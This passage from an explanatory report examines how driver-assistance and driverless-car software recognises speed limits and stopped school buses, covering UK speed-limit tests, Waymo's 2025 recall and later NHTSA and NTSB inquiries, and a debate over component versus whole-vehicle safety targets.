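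Counting changes also doesn't measure how wrong the displayed limit is. Al-Ani said the Tesla was usually 10 mph out when it made an error, while the BMW was much further from the correct number. The BMW, which scored best on both measures, may therefore have made some of the most dangerous mistakes. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If the cruise control follows such a misreading, the car could brake or accelerate suddenly. Thatcham recommends that the software use a simple list of legal limits to reject these values.

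These results are weak evidence about sign detectors alone, because ISA combines cameras with maps. Al-Ani attributed some of the Tesla's errors to poor map data in the countryside and others to LED signs. The published figures don't separate misread signs from missed signs or outdated maps, and they cover only three car models. They do show that a car can meet a distance target and still often be wrong at the signs. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has added on-road checks of speed limit accuracy to its tests, according to Auto Express.

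### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. This rule is relevant to sign recognition because the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts signs and signals mounted on buses as traffic control devices.

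NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With that release, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

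The cars were already responding to the bus when they made the wrong decision, and that account describes no failure to detect the bus, its lights or its stop arm. Waymo did name failed recognition as a possible cause in its June 2026 filing on freeway construction zones. The filing, published by NHTSA, cites wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

Waymo finished installing the corrected software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

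A later incident in Austin had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

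The car's query suggests that its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so perception may have contributed. But the car had stopped, and it drove on after a person gave the wrong answer. Asking a human is a common fallback when detection is uncertain, and this incident shows that a safety case must also include evidence of the human's accuracy. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

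On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo responded that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

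The fix did not end the problem, since incidents continued after it, but the fact that a majority came after the fix doesn't show that the problem got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. If there had been ten incidents a month for those two months and then two a month for a year, 24 of the 44 incidents, or 55%, would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

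### Whether to set targets for components

Supporters of component targets want thresholds that are testable before a car goes on sale. A manufacturer can run a new detector on the same images overnight and compare it with the old one, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test. Cheng and colleagues would want such a target to be derived from the safety goal. For the stop sign claim, it could be a maximum miss rate for stop signs 24 pixels wide, reported separately for day, night and rain.

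Critics reply that only evidence about the whole vehicle counts, because a car can drive dangerously even when its components score well. The recall supports them, because a test of how well Waymo's cars detect stop arms would probably have given the same result before and after the August release. The company traced the fault to a change in how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The studies of altered signs and production cars also support the critics, since whether a sign fooled a detector was a poor predictor of whether it would fool a car.

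Yet the recall also shows a weakness in whole-vehicle evidence, which is that miles driven with one version of the software are weak evidence about the next. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the company says the fault first appeared in the release dated August 2025. Evidence about rare situations also accumulates slowly, and total mileage doesn't show how often the cars met a stopped school bus.

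The European speed limit rule tests what the system tells the driver, regardless of how it found the limit. This approach avoids relying on a detector score, but the regulator still has to choose a good measure, as the MG's scores of 91% and 74% show. An equivalent test for stopped school buses would use a set of staged encounters, repeated after every software release. The car would pass only if it stopped and stayed stopped until the bus retracted its arm and turned off its lights.

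Staged tests can't show how often cars fail in traffic, which requires counts of both encounters and failures. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It asked separately how the cars detect and classify such buses, what role remote assistants play and how the software decides to proceed, so that it could examine each possible cause. The recall report filed a week later gives the 12 citations but not the number of encounters.
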